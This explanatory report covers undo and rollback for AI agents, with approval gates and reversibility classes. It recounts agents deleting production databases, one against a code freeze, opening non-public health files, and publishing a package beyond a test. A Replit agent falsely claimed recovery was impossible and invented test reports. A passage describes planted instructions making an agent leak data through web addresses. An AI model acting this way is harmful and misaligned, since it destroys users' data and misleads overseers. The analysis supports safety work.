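μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × violated service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁ to w₃ are positive numbers, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. A repair then goes through three steps:

1. The repair agent records the present state and its severity.
2. It runs a series of at most 20 commands, during which no other agent may change anything.
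3. If the severity is no higher than before, the repair stands. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

To make the third step possible, STRATUS keeps a stack, a list in which the newest entry comes off first. Each entry holds a command and the earlier configuration of the part that the command changed. The undo agent takes off one entry at a time and has the cloud platform restore that part to its earlier configuration.

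| Repair | Severity before | During | At the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12 | 18 | 9 | Stands |
| Install an update | 15 | 22 | 11 | Stands |
| Install a faulty update | 15 | 24 | 30 | Undone, back to 15 |

Chen and colleagues prove that no repair can leave the severity above its starting level. Each repair either ends with the severity at or below that level or returns the system to the state in which the repair began, so the same holds for any number of repairs in a row. That state is already broken, so it isn't safe in the usual sense.

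The proof assumes that an undo restores the earlier state exactly. To make this assumption more realistic, STRATUS refuses commands that have no undo and replaces some commands with reversible ones. For example, if the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup disk instead. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems, and that their rules may not catch every destructive command.

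The proof also doesn't capture everything customers experience. In the third repair, the severity reached 30 before the undo. The paper counts this as hidden because the other agents don't see it, but any customer whose order failed in those minutes noticed. The score also can't reflect damage that raises no alert, such as an update that deletes old orders.

In tests with the GPT-4o model, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a collection of simulated cloud failures. The next best agent averaged 46%. To isolate the effect of undoing, Chen and colleagues ran two reduced versions:

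| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying helped very little when each attempt started with the last one's changes still in place. The sample of thirteen problems is small, but the difference is large. The AgentRewind experiments found a difference in the same direction.

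On ITBench, a second collection of problems, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 (50%), while ITBench's own agent solved about 9%. In eight of the problems, though, STRATUS benefited from a quirk of the test that made the simulated fault disappear when a program restarted. Chen and colleagues note that restarting may not fix real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting or a broken machine.

### Deadlines set by airlines, banks and exchanges

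STRATUS controls both the change and its undo. But when an agent deals with another organisation, that organisation or the law determines whether the action can be reversed, and for how long.

For flights booked at least a week before departure, US rules require airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to allow free cancellation within 24 hours. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but not from hotel bookings for fixed dates.

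The time limit for reversing a payment depends on the payment method. In the United States, a consumer has 60 days to dispute a credit-card billing error in writing, counted from the first statement that shows it. With an ordinary European direct debit, the payer can demand the money back within eight weeks without giving a reason, or within 13 months if the debit was unauthorised. A European instant transfer arrives within ten seconds, and after that the sender's bank can generally only ask for the money back. When an agent can choose the payment method, its choice therefore affects how long a mistaken payment can be reversed.

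If an agent used its owner's card with permission and the seller delivered what the agent ordered, there may be no billing error to dispute, even though the owner wanted something else. Even a successful dispute can just move the loss to a seller who has already shipped the goods.

Stock exchanges can cancel trades made at clearly erroneous prices. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price before the collapse. According to the regulators' joint report, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

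The exchanges chose the 60% limit after the event, so nobody trading that afternoon could know which trades would stand. The cancellations also caused losses. Suppose a trader bought 100 shares at $10 that had cost $40 before the collapse, and sold them minutes later at $35. The exchange would cancel the purchase, which was 75% below the earlier price, but not the sale, which was only 12.5% below. The trader would then owe 100 shares he didn't have, and would lose $500 if he had to buy them at $40. The exchange treated the two trades separately, although the sale depended on the purchase. DART checks for this kind of dependency before it restores a subtask.

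Later in 2010 the regulators approved fixed limits for cancelling trades. In an event involving more than 20 stocks, a trade could be cancelled only if its price was off by at least 30%. Most of Knight Capital's erroneous trades in 2012 didn't meet that limit, so they stood.

### How rarely agents have a way back

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They describe rollback as "the rarest capability" in the cycle of storing, using and correcting that information, and found far more work on collecting and retrieving information than on recovering from errors in it. They say their collection maps the field but isn't a complete count. It covers publications, so it doesn't show how many products in use have a rollback function.

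Ding and colleagues also argue that every outside commitment must remain traceable to the stored information that authorised it. The shop's log entry for each email should therefore name the version of the price list that the email contained. When the checker finds an error in the 9:05 version, the shop can then look up which customers need a correction. Without that link, the shop has to write to everyone or hope that the affected customers notice.

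## Actions that could not be undone

Restoring data and paying compensation do not undo every effect. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted a software company's live database. The company got its data back about two days later, but the two days without it caused lasting harm.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live data that customers use. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a set of login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage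 at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. The volume held the production database.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April | One call deletes the volume and its backups in nine seconds. Crane alerts Railway on X within ten minutes. |
| Saturday 25 April | Drivers arrive to collect cars, and the rental companies have no record of them. PocketOS restores a backup that is three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still can't tell Crane whether it can recover the rest. |
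| Sunday 26 or Monday 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data. |
| Tuesday 28 April | Railway publishes its own account. |

The backups disappeared with the data because Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself. Crane hadn't known this, although it was in Railway's documentation. The access token the agent used also had far more authority than its original purpose required.

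Railway's website already delayed the deletion of a volume by 48 hours, so a person could cancel a mistaken deletion there. But the agent used the company's programming interface, where the same deletion took effect immediately, according to Railway's account of the incident (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). In the terms of Zhai and colleagues, the action was reversible on the website but looked irreversible through the interface. A designer who classified "delete a volume" from experience with the website would have misclassified the agent's action.

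Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the interface and now delays the deletion of backups too. This would have been enough for PocketOS, since Crane noticed within minutes, but it may not be enough for a business that closes at weekends. If an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on Friday, the delay ends at 4 p.m. on Sunday, 16 hours before staff return at 8 a.m. on Monday.

### How much PocketOS got back

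Crane's long post describes three months of reservations as gone, but he wrote it on the Saturday, before the recovery. Anyone who read only that post would think the loss was permanent.

Crane later said, however, that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes", according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), a report for ABC News. Leib dates that announcement to Sunday, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reproduces Crane's post announcing the recovery, dated Monday 27 April. The dates may differ only because of time zones. Cooper confirmed the restoration to ABC on the Wednesday, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data".

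According to the latest first-hand account, the data was restored. The claim that nothing is missing comes from Railway, which has an interest in making it. Crane's quoted statements are consistent with that claim but don't go as far, and Tom's Hardware reports that the data was restored "apparently in full".

The recovered data came from what Railway calls disaster backups. The company keeps these at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent could use its token to delete the volume and everything stored with it, but evidently couldn't reach these copies.

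Crane and Cooper both count the 30 minutes from when they got in touch directly. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that recovery took about two days from the deletion. If both figures are right, nearly all of the delay came before anyone started the restoration that worked. A faster restore would then have saved PocketOS very little time, but support staff who knew about the disaster backups could have saved it most of the weekend.

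### Lost time

A reservation record loses most of its value once the customer has left. If a driver is due at 9:00 on Saturday, the rental company needs the record by then. If a copy arrives on Sunday, the company can still settle the bill, but it's too late to prepare the car or shorten the queue at the desk.

Crane spent the Saturday helping his customers rebuild their lost bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and records from Stripe, a payment processor. The later recovery of the data made much of this work unnecessary, but the hours had already been spent. If 20 rental companies each had two employees rebuilding bookings for six hours, they would have lost 240 working hours, compared with 40 if the data had been recovered after one hour.

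Restoring data late can also create more work. The disaster backup can't have contained anything entered after the deletion, and the rental companies had kept working all weekend with the old backup and whatever they had rebuilt by hand. Neither version was complete, so somebody presumably had to combine them. Replacing the current database with the recovered one would have erased the weekend's entries, just as restoring a whole file erased later edits in the tests by Waghmare and Sufi. Adding the recovered records to the current ones could have listed the same booking twice.

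After PocketOS loaded the three-month-old backup, its newest customers were missing from its database, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. The later recovery brought back their accounts, which probably shortened the work.

### Information with no other copy

No recovery method can restore data once its last copy is gone. Many backups cover only certain kinds of loss, so whether a copy is the last one depends on how the data was lost.

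A thread on Railway's help forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, shows where the line between what can and cannot be undone can fall. A business that teaches science to children in Atlantic Canada had deleted a group of tables in its live database. It had no backups of its own and asked Railway for the kind of snapshot that had saved PocketOS. Someone replied that the two situations were very different. The agent at PocketOS had deleted the volume itself, and Railway keeps a safeguard for that. In the other case, the volume was still there, and an authorised user had only changed its contents.

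The new 48-hour delay has the same limit. It starts only when a volume is deleted, so it doesn't start if an agent empties every table in a database. To protect its database contents against this, the shop in the earlier examples would need separate backups that its agent can't delete.

When no copy exists, people can sometimes rebuild the information from traces elsewhere, as Crane's customers did, but the new record will have gaps. For example, a payment shows the amount and the date, but perhaps not that the driver asked for a child seat. Some information leaves no traces, such as notes from a phone call that nobody else wrote down. The person who made the notes may remember part of the call, so it's worth asking them soon.

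### False reports that recovery is impossible

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language descriptions, deleted an app's live database. The app belonged to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He had ordered a code freeze, and says he told the agent eleven times in capital letters to change nothing. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records about executives and more than 1,196 about companies.

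The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database and that Replit's rollback function didn't cover databases. Both statements were wrong. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's 19 July post saying "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) writes that he recovered the data manually, which may just mean that he started the rollback himself. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback function that explicitly includes database changes.

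SaaStr plausibly attributes the error to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. A language model can still write a confident sentence about a backup it has never checked, and that sentence looks the same as one based on a check. SaaStr says the false information nearly prevented the recovery.

The agent at PocketOS made a similar mistake. In its written explanation, it called deleting a volume the most "irreversible action possible", although Railway had a copy at another site. Some of the wrong information also came from Railway. Its website made the ordinary backups look unavailable. According to its documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups, which left unclear whether Railway had others. For more than 30 hours, the people at Railway dealing with Crane couldn't give him an answer.

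People and agents also make the opposite mistake of assuming, before they act, that an action is reversible when it isn't. The agent at PocketOS sent its command because it wrongly assumed that the deletion would stay within the test environment. Git's soft reset was also not an exact undo. Such assumptions make people and agents careless. When they wrongly believe that an action is irreversible, they give up on recovery, and if they give up for long enough, the provider deletes its last copy on schedule and the loss becomes permanent.

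A recovery is therefore worth attempting even when success seems unlikely. Suppose rebuilding a database by hand takes 40 hours (2,400 minutes) and trying a rollback takes 10 minutes. The attempt saves time on average if its chance of success is more than 10 in 2,400, or about 0.4%. This assumes that the attempt does no damage, so the safest way is to load the old copy into a separate database and compare it with the live one before replacing anything.

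The best evidence that a business can undo a deletion is a recent test in which someone deleted a dummy database and restored it. The next best is a list of all copies, with the age of each and who can delete it. An agent can help compile the list, but its answer about whether a deletion can be undone shouldn't count as evidence.

Lemkin's lost time was harder to recover than his data. He had spent more than 100 hours on the app, and three and a half days of that work had cost him $607.70 on top of his monthly subscription. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised him a refund, but it could not restore the hours. Masad also announced changes for all users, including automatic separation of test and live databases. Lemkin's app had used a single database for both.

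### Decisions that others have already made

Rolling back a system doesn't reverse the decisions people made based on what it told them. On the day the database disappeared, Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and false reports, including reports about its tests. Restoring the database doesn't show which of his decisions he based on those reports. He would have to review his decisions one by one, and he may not remember why he made each one.

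The car rental companies faced a similar problem with their customers. Suppose a company finds no booking for its last car on Saturday morning and rents it to a walk-in customer. The driver who had reserved the car arrives at 10:00. When the reservation reappears on Sunday, it confirms that the driver had booked the car, which is now 300 kilometres away. The company can refund the booking and pay for a taxi, but neither payment would come close to compensating a driver who missed a wedding.

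Taking the car back from the walk-in customer would move the loss to somebody who had done nothing wrong. For this reason, laws and market rules often protect the person who relied on a transaction, and most of Knight Capital's mistaken trades in 2012 were not cancelled.

The number of such decisions grows until a correction arrives. In the price-list example, the wrong prices go out at 9:07. If the customer reads a correction at 9:25, she may have done nothing yet. By 10:00 she may have placed an order, and by the afternoon she may have promised her own customers a price based on the shop's. The shop can write to her, but it doesn't know who her customers are, so only she can correct what she told them.

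### Disclosure

In 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Opening the files left them in place, so rolling back the portal would achieve nothing. An outside person or system would still have the contents.

The harm from disclosing files depends on what they contain, and especially on whether the disclosed facts can be changed. If a file contains a password, the owner can replace it, which makes the old one useless but doesn't undo anything someone did with it before the change. A home address is much harder to replace, because the person would have to move. A diagnosis can't be changed at all. The organisation can warn the patient and help if somebody misuses the information, but it can't make anyone forget it.

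If only software has read a file, the disclosure is more likely to be contained, because deleting a copy removes it. But the recovery mechanism makes more copies. An agent's conversation record includes the text of the files it has read, and every later checkpoint includes that record. The company that runs the model may also log the session, and the log may later become training data. Rolling the agent back to a checkpoint from before it opened the file clears its working record but does not delete the later checkpoints, the company's log or any training data made from it.

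Investigators need the logs to find out which files the agent opened and whose data they contain, so deleting everything immediately would hinder them. One compromise is to restrict access to the logs until the investigators have identified the people affected, and then delete the contents, keeping only the file names, the times and a checksum of each file.

A disclosure can also go unnoticed for longer than a deletion. Somebody soon complains about missing records, but everything keeps working after records have only been read, and the problem shows up only in an access log. The owner may therefore learn of it weeks later, when more copies already exist.

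### Spread to other people's systems

In another incident in 2026, an Anthropic model published a software package during testing, and the package ran on 15 systems outside the test. A package is a bundle of code that other programs can download and install, often without a person looking at it first.

The publisher can withdraw a package to prevent new installations, but this usually doesn't remove the copies people have already installed. Those copies are on other people's machines, and the publisher has no right to log in and remove them. Rolling back the test environment doesn't remove them either. The most the publisher can do is quickly tell the owners exactly what the code did and offer to pay for the repair.

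Each owner then has to recover their machine separately. They disconnect it, restore a copy from before the installation, and replace any passwords the code could have read. An owner who keeps backups for seven days but hears about the package after ten no longer has a clean copy. The detection delay now includes the time the news takes to arrive, which the owner couldn't have planned for. The owner can still rebuild the machine from scratch, but that takes longer.

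Withdrawing a package quickly matters in the same way as halting a system quickly. If 40 machines an hour install the package, withdrawing it after half an hour leaves 20 to clean up, while waiting a day leaves 960. Somebody can contact the owners of 15 systems individually, but with thousands the publisher has to rely on public warnings, which some owners won't see.

A count of affected systems can be too low because it usually includes only machines that left a trace investigators could find. A machine that ran the code while offline might never be counted. If the code copied data from a machine, cleaning the machine doesn't retrieve the copy, so the owner also has to deal with the disclosure.

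### Injury and death

An injured person has no checkpoint to return to, so medical treatment is a kind of forward recovery. Money can replace lost wages and pay for care. After a death, money can support the family, but it can't help the person who died.

The first minutes after an injury can determine how serious it becomes, so the system should stop in a way that doesn't add to the harm and call for help, even if this slows its own recovery. A recovery step can also injure someone, as when a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after it had already stopped.

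Lost data can lead to injury too. PocketOS, whose customers rented out cars, was without its recent data for about two days. Suppose an agent instead deleted the schedule of a clinic that provides dialysis, a treatment that cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Most of these patients need it about three times a week. Even if the clinic recovered every entry after two days, a patient who missed a session because nobody knew to expect her might be in hospital.

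The two deletions involved the same command, the same backup and the same two days, so an engineer who looks only at the database would treat them alike. The consequences differ because of what people needed the data for in the meantime. A clinic can reduce the danger by keeping a printed copy of the next three days' appointments, which no agent can delete.

### The four agent incidents compared

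Where a company can still take a step, the table says what is possible without implying that the company has done it.

| Incident | Restored | Compensated for | Remained | Earlier measure that would have changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The database, completely according to Railway | Missing bookings, which people rebuilt by hand | A lost Saturday for PocketOS and its customers | The 48-hour deletion delay that Railway's website already had |
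| Replit, July 2025 | The database, by rollback | Charges, through a promised refund | Hours of work, and decisions based on false reports | Separate databases for testing and live use |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | Nothing was missing | Warnings and replaced passwords can reduce the harm | Knowledge of the contents, and any copies | A block, outside the agent's control, on sites its task didn't require |
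| Package on 15 systems, 2026 | Each owner can restore or rebuild their own machine | The publisher can pay for the clean-up | The owners' time, and any data the code copied | A test environment that couldn't publish anything to the outside |

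## Identifying irreversible actions before they are taken

The agent at PocketOS deleted a volume because it guessed wrongly what its command would affect. If irreversible commands had been marked in advance, a program could have held this one until a person approved it. Waghmare and Sufi, who ran the file, Git and browser tests described earlier, propose recording whether the actions of each tool an agent can use are reversible.

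### Five classes of action

Their scheme has five classes. The last column applies it to the shop's agent.

| Class | What it takes to recover | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act | Reads the stock list |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there | Act, then notify | Edits a private draft after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Books a hotel with a fixed cancellation fee |
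| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Removes a colleague's access to the shop's files |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing restores the situation or makes up for the effect | Never act without explicit permission | Emails the price list to a customer |

A call with several effects gets the class of its worst effect. A call that the program doesn't recognise gets R4.

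R1 is the hardest class to justify, because exact restoration has three requirements:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists.
2. The agent already has the authority to write that state back without anyone's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

If the agent changes a price on the shop's public website, it may know the old price and have permission to restore it. But once a customer has seen the new price, the change fails the third requirement.

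The class can also depend on a call's arguments, the details that the agent passes to the tool. A file-editing tool may offer a preview, which is R0 because it doesn't change the file. With the preview off, editing a private file is R1 if the software has confirmed that it saved a copy. In the study's tests, when the software couldn't save a copy, the edit counted as R4 and didn't run.

A rule that lowers a call's class has to describe a narrow, safe form of that call. A database query that begins with SELECT usually only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data. The study's own review nearly missed such a detail when an AI assistant suggested R0 for a browser search tool and overlooked an option that names an output file.

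### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In their draft, 333 tools are in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the tools that change anything are in R4. These are counts of tools, so they don't show how often agents take irreversible actions.

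Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower.

| Class in the draft | Tools rated | Same class in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The two sets of ratings mostly agree about harmless and irreversible tools, but hardly at all about restorable ones. Some of the disagreement is over what counts as an effect. Suppose a tool changes a calendar entry, and the calendar automatically notifies the guests. In the draft, the rating depends only on whether the agent can restore the entry. A reviewer who counts the notification as a disclosure would choose R4. The ratings also differ over who can carry out the recovery and whether to allow for a possible failure.

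The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, which makes the match look worse than it would across the registry. Weighting each class by its share of the 536 tools raises the match to about 74%. The review also wasn't independent, because Sufi, one of the two authors, approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI assistant had proposed them. The disagreement still matters in practice, because the default gate requires approval for tools rated R2 or higher. An agent could use all 31 tools that the draft rated R1 without approval, but 30 of them would need it under the review's ratings.

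MCP tools can already carry hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes for 481 tools, and 118 of those classes differed from the ones in their draft classification. For 20 tools, an operator relying on the hints would have skipped an approval that the draft requires, and for 41, the operator would have requested one that it doesn't require. Since the draft is uncertain, this comparison doesn't show which classes are right.

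### What a gate would have caught

The researchers next replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two collections of test tasks. The agent did ordinary work in 1,209 of the runs and came across planted malicious instructions in the other 949. For each recorded call, the researchers checked whether a given rule would have triggered a request for approval. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

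| Rule for requesting approval | Harmful actions covered, out of 29 | Requests in benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only for high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| For every action that writes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The last row shows where the gain came from. Opening a web page looks like R0, but the agent sends the page's address to the site, and the address can contain text. A planted instruction could tell the agent to read a customer list and then open a page on the attacker's site with the list in the address. Once the agent has read any data, the session guard therefore counts every later call that could send something out as R4, unless the operator has approved all of that call's destinations. All 11 extra cases depend on treating web visits this way. A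 simple rule about reading and writing could probably catch them too if it counted web visits as writing.

The nine extra requests in benign runs are a net increase. Requests rose from 34 to 47 in tasks involving the workplace chat program Slack, but fell from 28 to 24 in office tasks. All 11 extra harmful actions were also in Slack tasks. A company whose agent browses the web all day could see a much larger increase in requests. The replay also counts a harmful action as covered if the gate would have requested approval, but it can't show whether a person would have refused.

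### Does saving a copy make every action reversible?

Instead of classifying actions, a system can make them reversible by saving the earlier state first. Fokou (2026) makes this a design principle in *PARALLAX*: "No action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible." In Fokou's software, the agent can only propose actions. A separate process checks them and saves a file's contents and metadata before overwriting or deleting it. By default, it keeps 100 copies for up to 30 days.

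Fokou limits the claim to the local system and recommends human approval for emails, published messages and other irreversible external actions. Even inside the system, a saved copy doesn't always make an action reversible. The file tests showed that restoring the copy can erase a colleague's later work unless somebody first saves the current version and merges the two. A copy also can't undo a disclosure, even in a shared folder that the software controls completely. Parallax instead guards against leaks by labeling sensitive data and blocking it from leaving.

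Like the limit of 20 in Hermes, the limit of 100 copies can be too low. A faulty run that overwrites 150 files may push out the first 50 copies. Fokou's software blocked 98.9% of 280 simulated attacks, but the evaluation covers blocking, false alarms and speed, not how often a rollback restored everything.

### Searching for a way back first

POLAR, the system by Kang and colleagues, looks for a complete way back before it lets an agent act:

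1. For each tool that changes something, a person who knows the business writes down which other tool undoes it, under what condition and with what loss.
2. When the agent proposes one or more calls, the software goes through them from newest to oldest. For each, it looks up an inverse and checks the condition against the current data.
3. Each inverse gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores w, the author's confidence in the entry. A conditional inverse scores w if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A compensation scores w × (1 − loss). An irreversible action scores 0.
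4. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step. Below 0.80, the software blocks the calls.

Suppose the shop's agent wants to book a hotel and a flight and then email the supplier. The hotel booking scores 0.99 because cancellation is free. Cancelling the flight costs a fee, so with w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 that booking scores 0.855. The email scores 0, so the whole sequence scores 0 and the software blocks it. The two bookings alone would score 0.855 and go ahead. POLAR doesn't test the inverse actions or simulate their results, so the ability to undo the bookings remains a hypothesis that depends on the entries being correct.

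Kang and colleagues tested POLAR in the same simulated customer service, and with the same six models, as the compensation lists described earlier.

| Business | Models that scored higher with POLAR | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.29 to 0.47 | 0.66 to 0.54 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.46 to 0.21 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.33 to 0.27 |

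In retail, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, including 150 returns attempted by one model. These are normal customer requests, so blocking them probably explains much of the loss, though nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or legitimate.

The search for an inverse may not explain the gains. A separate airline test kept only the entries that were exact inverses. The airline has none, so this version blocked nearly every change. It improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The difference could easily be chance, but the result gives no evidence that searching for an inverse works better than blocking nearly every change.

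### A rule for when to ask

Knowing an action's class doesn't settle whether a person should approve it. A simple rule is to ask when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the action is wrong, L the loss that would remain after rollback and compensation, and C the cost of asking. Suppose a request takes the shopkeeper two minutes, worth $1.

- The agent wants to rewrite a private draft and has saved a copy. There is a 5% chance of a mistake, but restoring the copy takes a minute and loses only $0.50 of time. The expected loss is 2.5 cents, so the agent should go ahead.
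- The agent wants to email new prices to 500 customers. The chance of a mistake is only 1%, but wrong prices would cost the shop $2,000 that it couldn't recover. The expected loss is $20, so the agent should ask.

The email needs approval although it is less likely to be wrong, because so much of the loss would remain.

This version of the rule assumes the shopkeeper notices every mistake. If she catches only a share q of them, asking is worth q × p × L. For the email, asking pays for itself if she catches more than 5% of mistakes. If she approves everything without reading it, asking costs $1 and prevents nothing. The shop then needs another safeguard, such as a delayed outbox or a first batch of five customers.

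### Approval fatigue

The share q tends to fall as requests become more frequent. In the benign runs of the replay, the session guard would have made about 1.6 requests per run. At that rate, a shop whose agent does 40 tasks a day would get 63 requests, and answering them carefully would take over two hours.

Few people keep reviewing every prompt carefully. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. A request to run a script,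 for example, can look routine without showing what the script does.

One remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut approval prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. This is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly. A language model can also review the requests, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) notes that users may have little or no control over it. Parallax limits how many requests a person can receive, so that an attacker can't wear them down, and refuses any request that goes unanswered for five minutes.

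Better prompts also help. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing users whether they could recover from the action. The email prompt could add "500 recipients, can't be recalled, prices changed since the last approved list" to the command. But describing one action isn't always enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Sharing a folder with a supplier is harmless unless the agent copied customer records into it ten minutes earlier.

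### When nobody knows the probability

The shop rarely knows p, but it can calculate the value below which asking isn't worthwhile. That value is C/L, which is 1 in 2,000 for the email. The shop would need good evidence that fewer than 1 email in 2,000 goes wrong before it could skip asking.

Such evidence takes a long time to collect. After n actions without a mistake, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The agent would have to send about 6,000 correct mailings in a row, and even then the estimate would apply only to similar conditions. A new currency, a new model or a web page with planted instructions can raise the error rate immediately.

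L can be uncertain too, and it may make no sense to put a sum of money on a leaked diagnosis or an injury. In such cases, a fixed rule, such as always asking before an R4 action, is better than a calculation with invented numbers. The formula is most useful for R2 actions, where the costs are known and limited.

### Learning which actions are reversible

All these methods require someone to describe the tools in advance. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, have tried to get agents to learn for themselves which actions can be undone.

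*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes training the robots mentioned earlier, which turn back when their estimated chance of returning to the start falls too low. In a small grid world, raising the turn-back threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without lengthening the solution. But a higher threshold can stop an agent from exploring places it could have left safely.

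*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Krakovna and colleagues, doesn't rely on returning to one particular state. It lowers the agent's reward when an action makes other states harder to reach than they would have been if the agent had done nothing. The reachability of a state s from the current state c is

R(c; s) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

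N is the number of steps the policy takes to reach the state, and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

Suppose a room contains two vases, so it has four possible states, depending on which vases are intact. If the number of steps doesn't matter, the agent can reach all four states at first, two after it breaks one vase, and one after it breaks both. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across the four states, which is 0.5 after the first vase breaks and 0.75 after the second. A simpler penalty for being unable to return to the starting state would be 1 after the first vase breaks and would stay there, so the agent would have no reason to spare the second. miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, describes this as a penalty that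 "maxes out". Averaging over all states is easy for two vases, but an office or a street has far too many states to list.

*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) describes a way to learn irreversibility from recordings without listing states. A neural network receives two moments from a recording in random order and predicts which came first. When a glass falls and shatters, the intact glass always comes first, so the network can predict the order with certainty. A rubber ball bounces back up, so either order is equally likely. If the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, the software treats the change as irreversible and can reduce the reward for such actions or block them. With blocking, even an agent that acted at random balanced a pole on a cart for the full 50,000 steps, while standard learning agents typically managed fewer than 3,000.

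The agent in a later paper, *When to Ask for Help* (2022), learns to recognise irreversible states and uses such estimates to decide when a person should intervene.

A more recent test, *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026), shows how these methods fail. It uses simulated robot tasks with a setting that makes mistakes increasingly hard to reverse. In a navigation task with the setting at its maximum, agents trained with Leave No Trace became permanently trapped in nearly all runs, but none did in a version where the same obstacle had a way out. Small risks also add up over long operation. If each step has a 0.1% chance of leading into a trap, the agent has a 37% chance of avoiding one for 1,000 steps and less than a 1% chance for 5,000.

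Shaik and Venkataraman also identify a flaw in learning from the order of events. An object that has fallen out of a robot's reach lies still, so every moment looks like the next, and a network trained this way can't tell it from an object resting safely on the table. Their own reversibility test tries escape routes from a saved copy of the simulation, which a robot in a real kitchen can't do. They found that an agent could often predict a trap accurately, but the prediction helped mainly when the agent could still avoid the trap.

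### When avoiding irreversible actions makes an agent useless

In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, a box pushed against a wall may be stuck there permanently. Ferret estimates that about half the levels require at least one irreversible move, for instance because a marked square is next to a wall. An agent that never made such a move would fail those levels. An agent that could make irreversible moves, but received a lower reward for doing so, solved almost every level.

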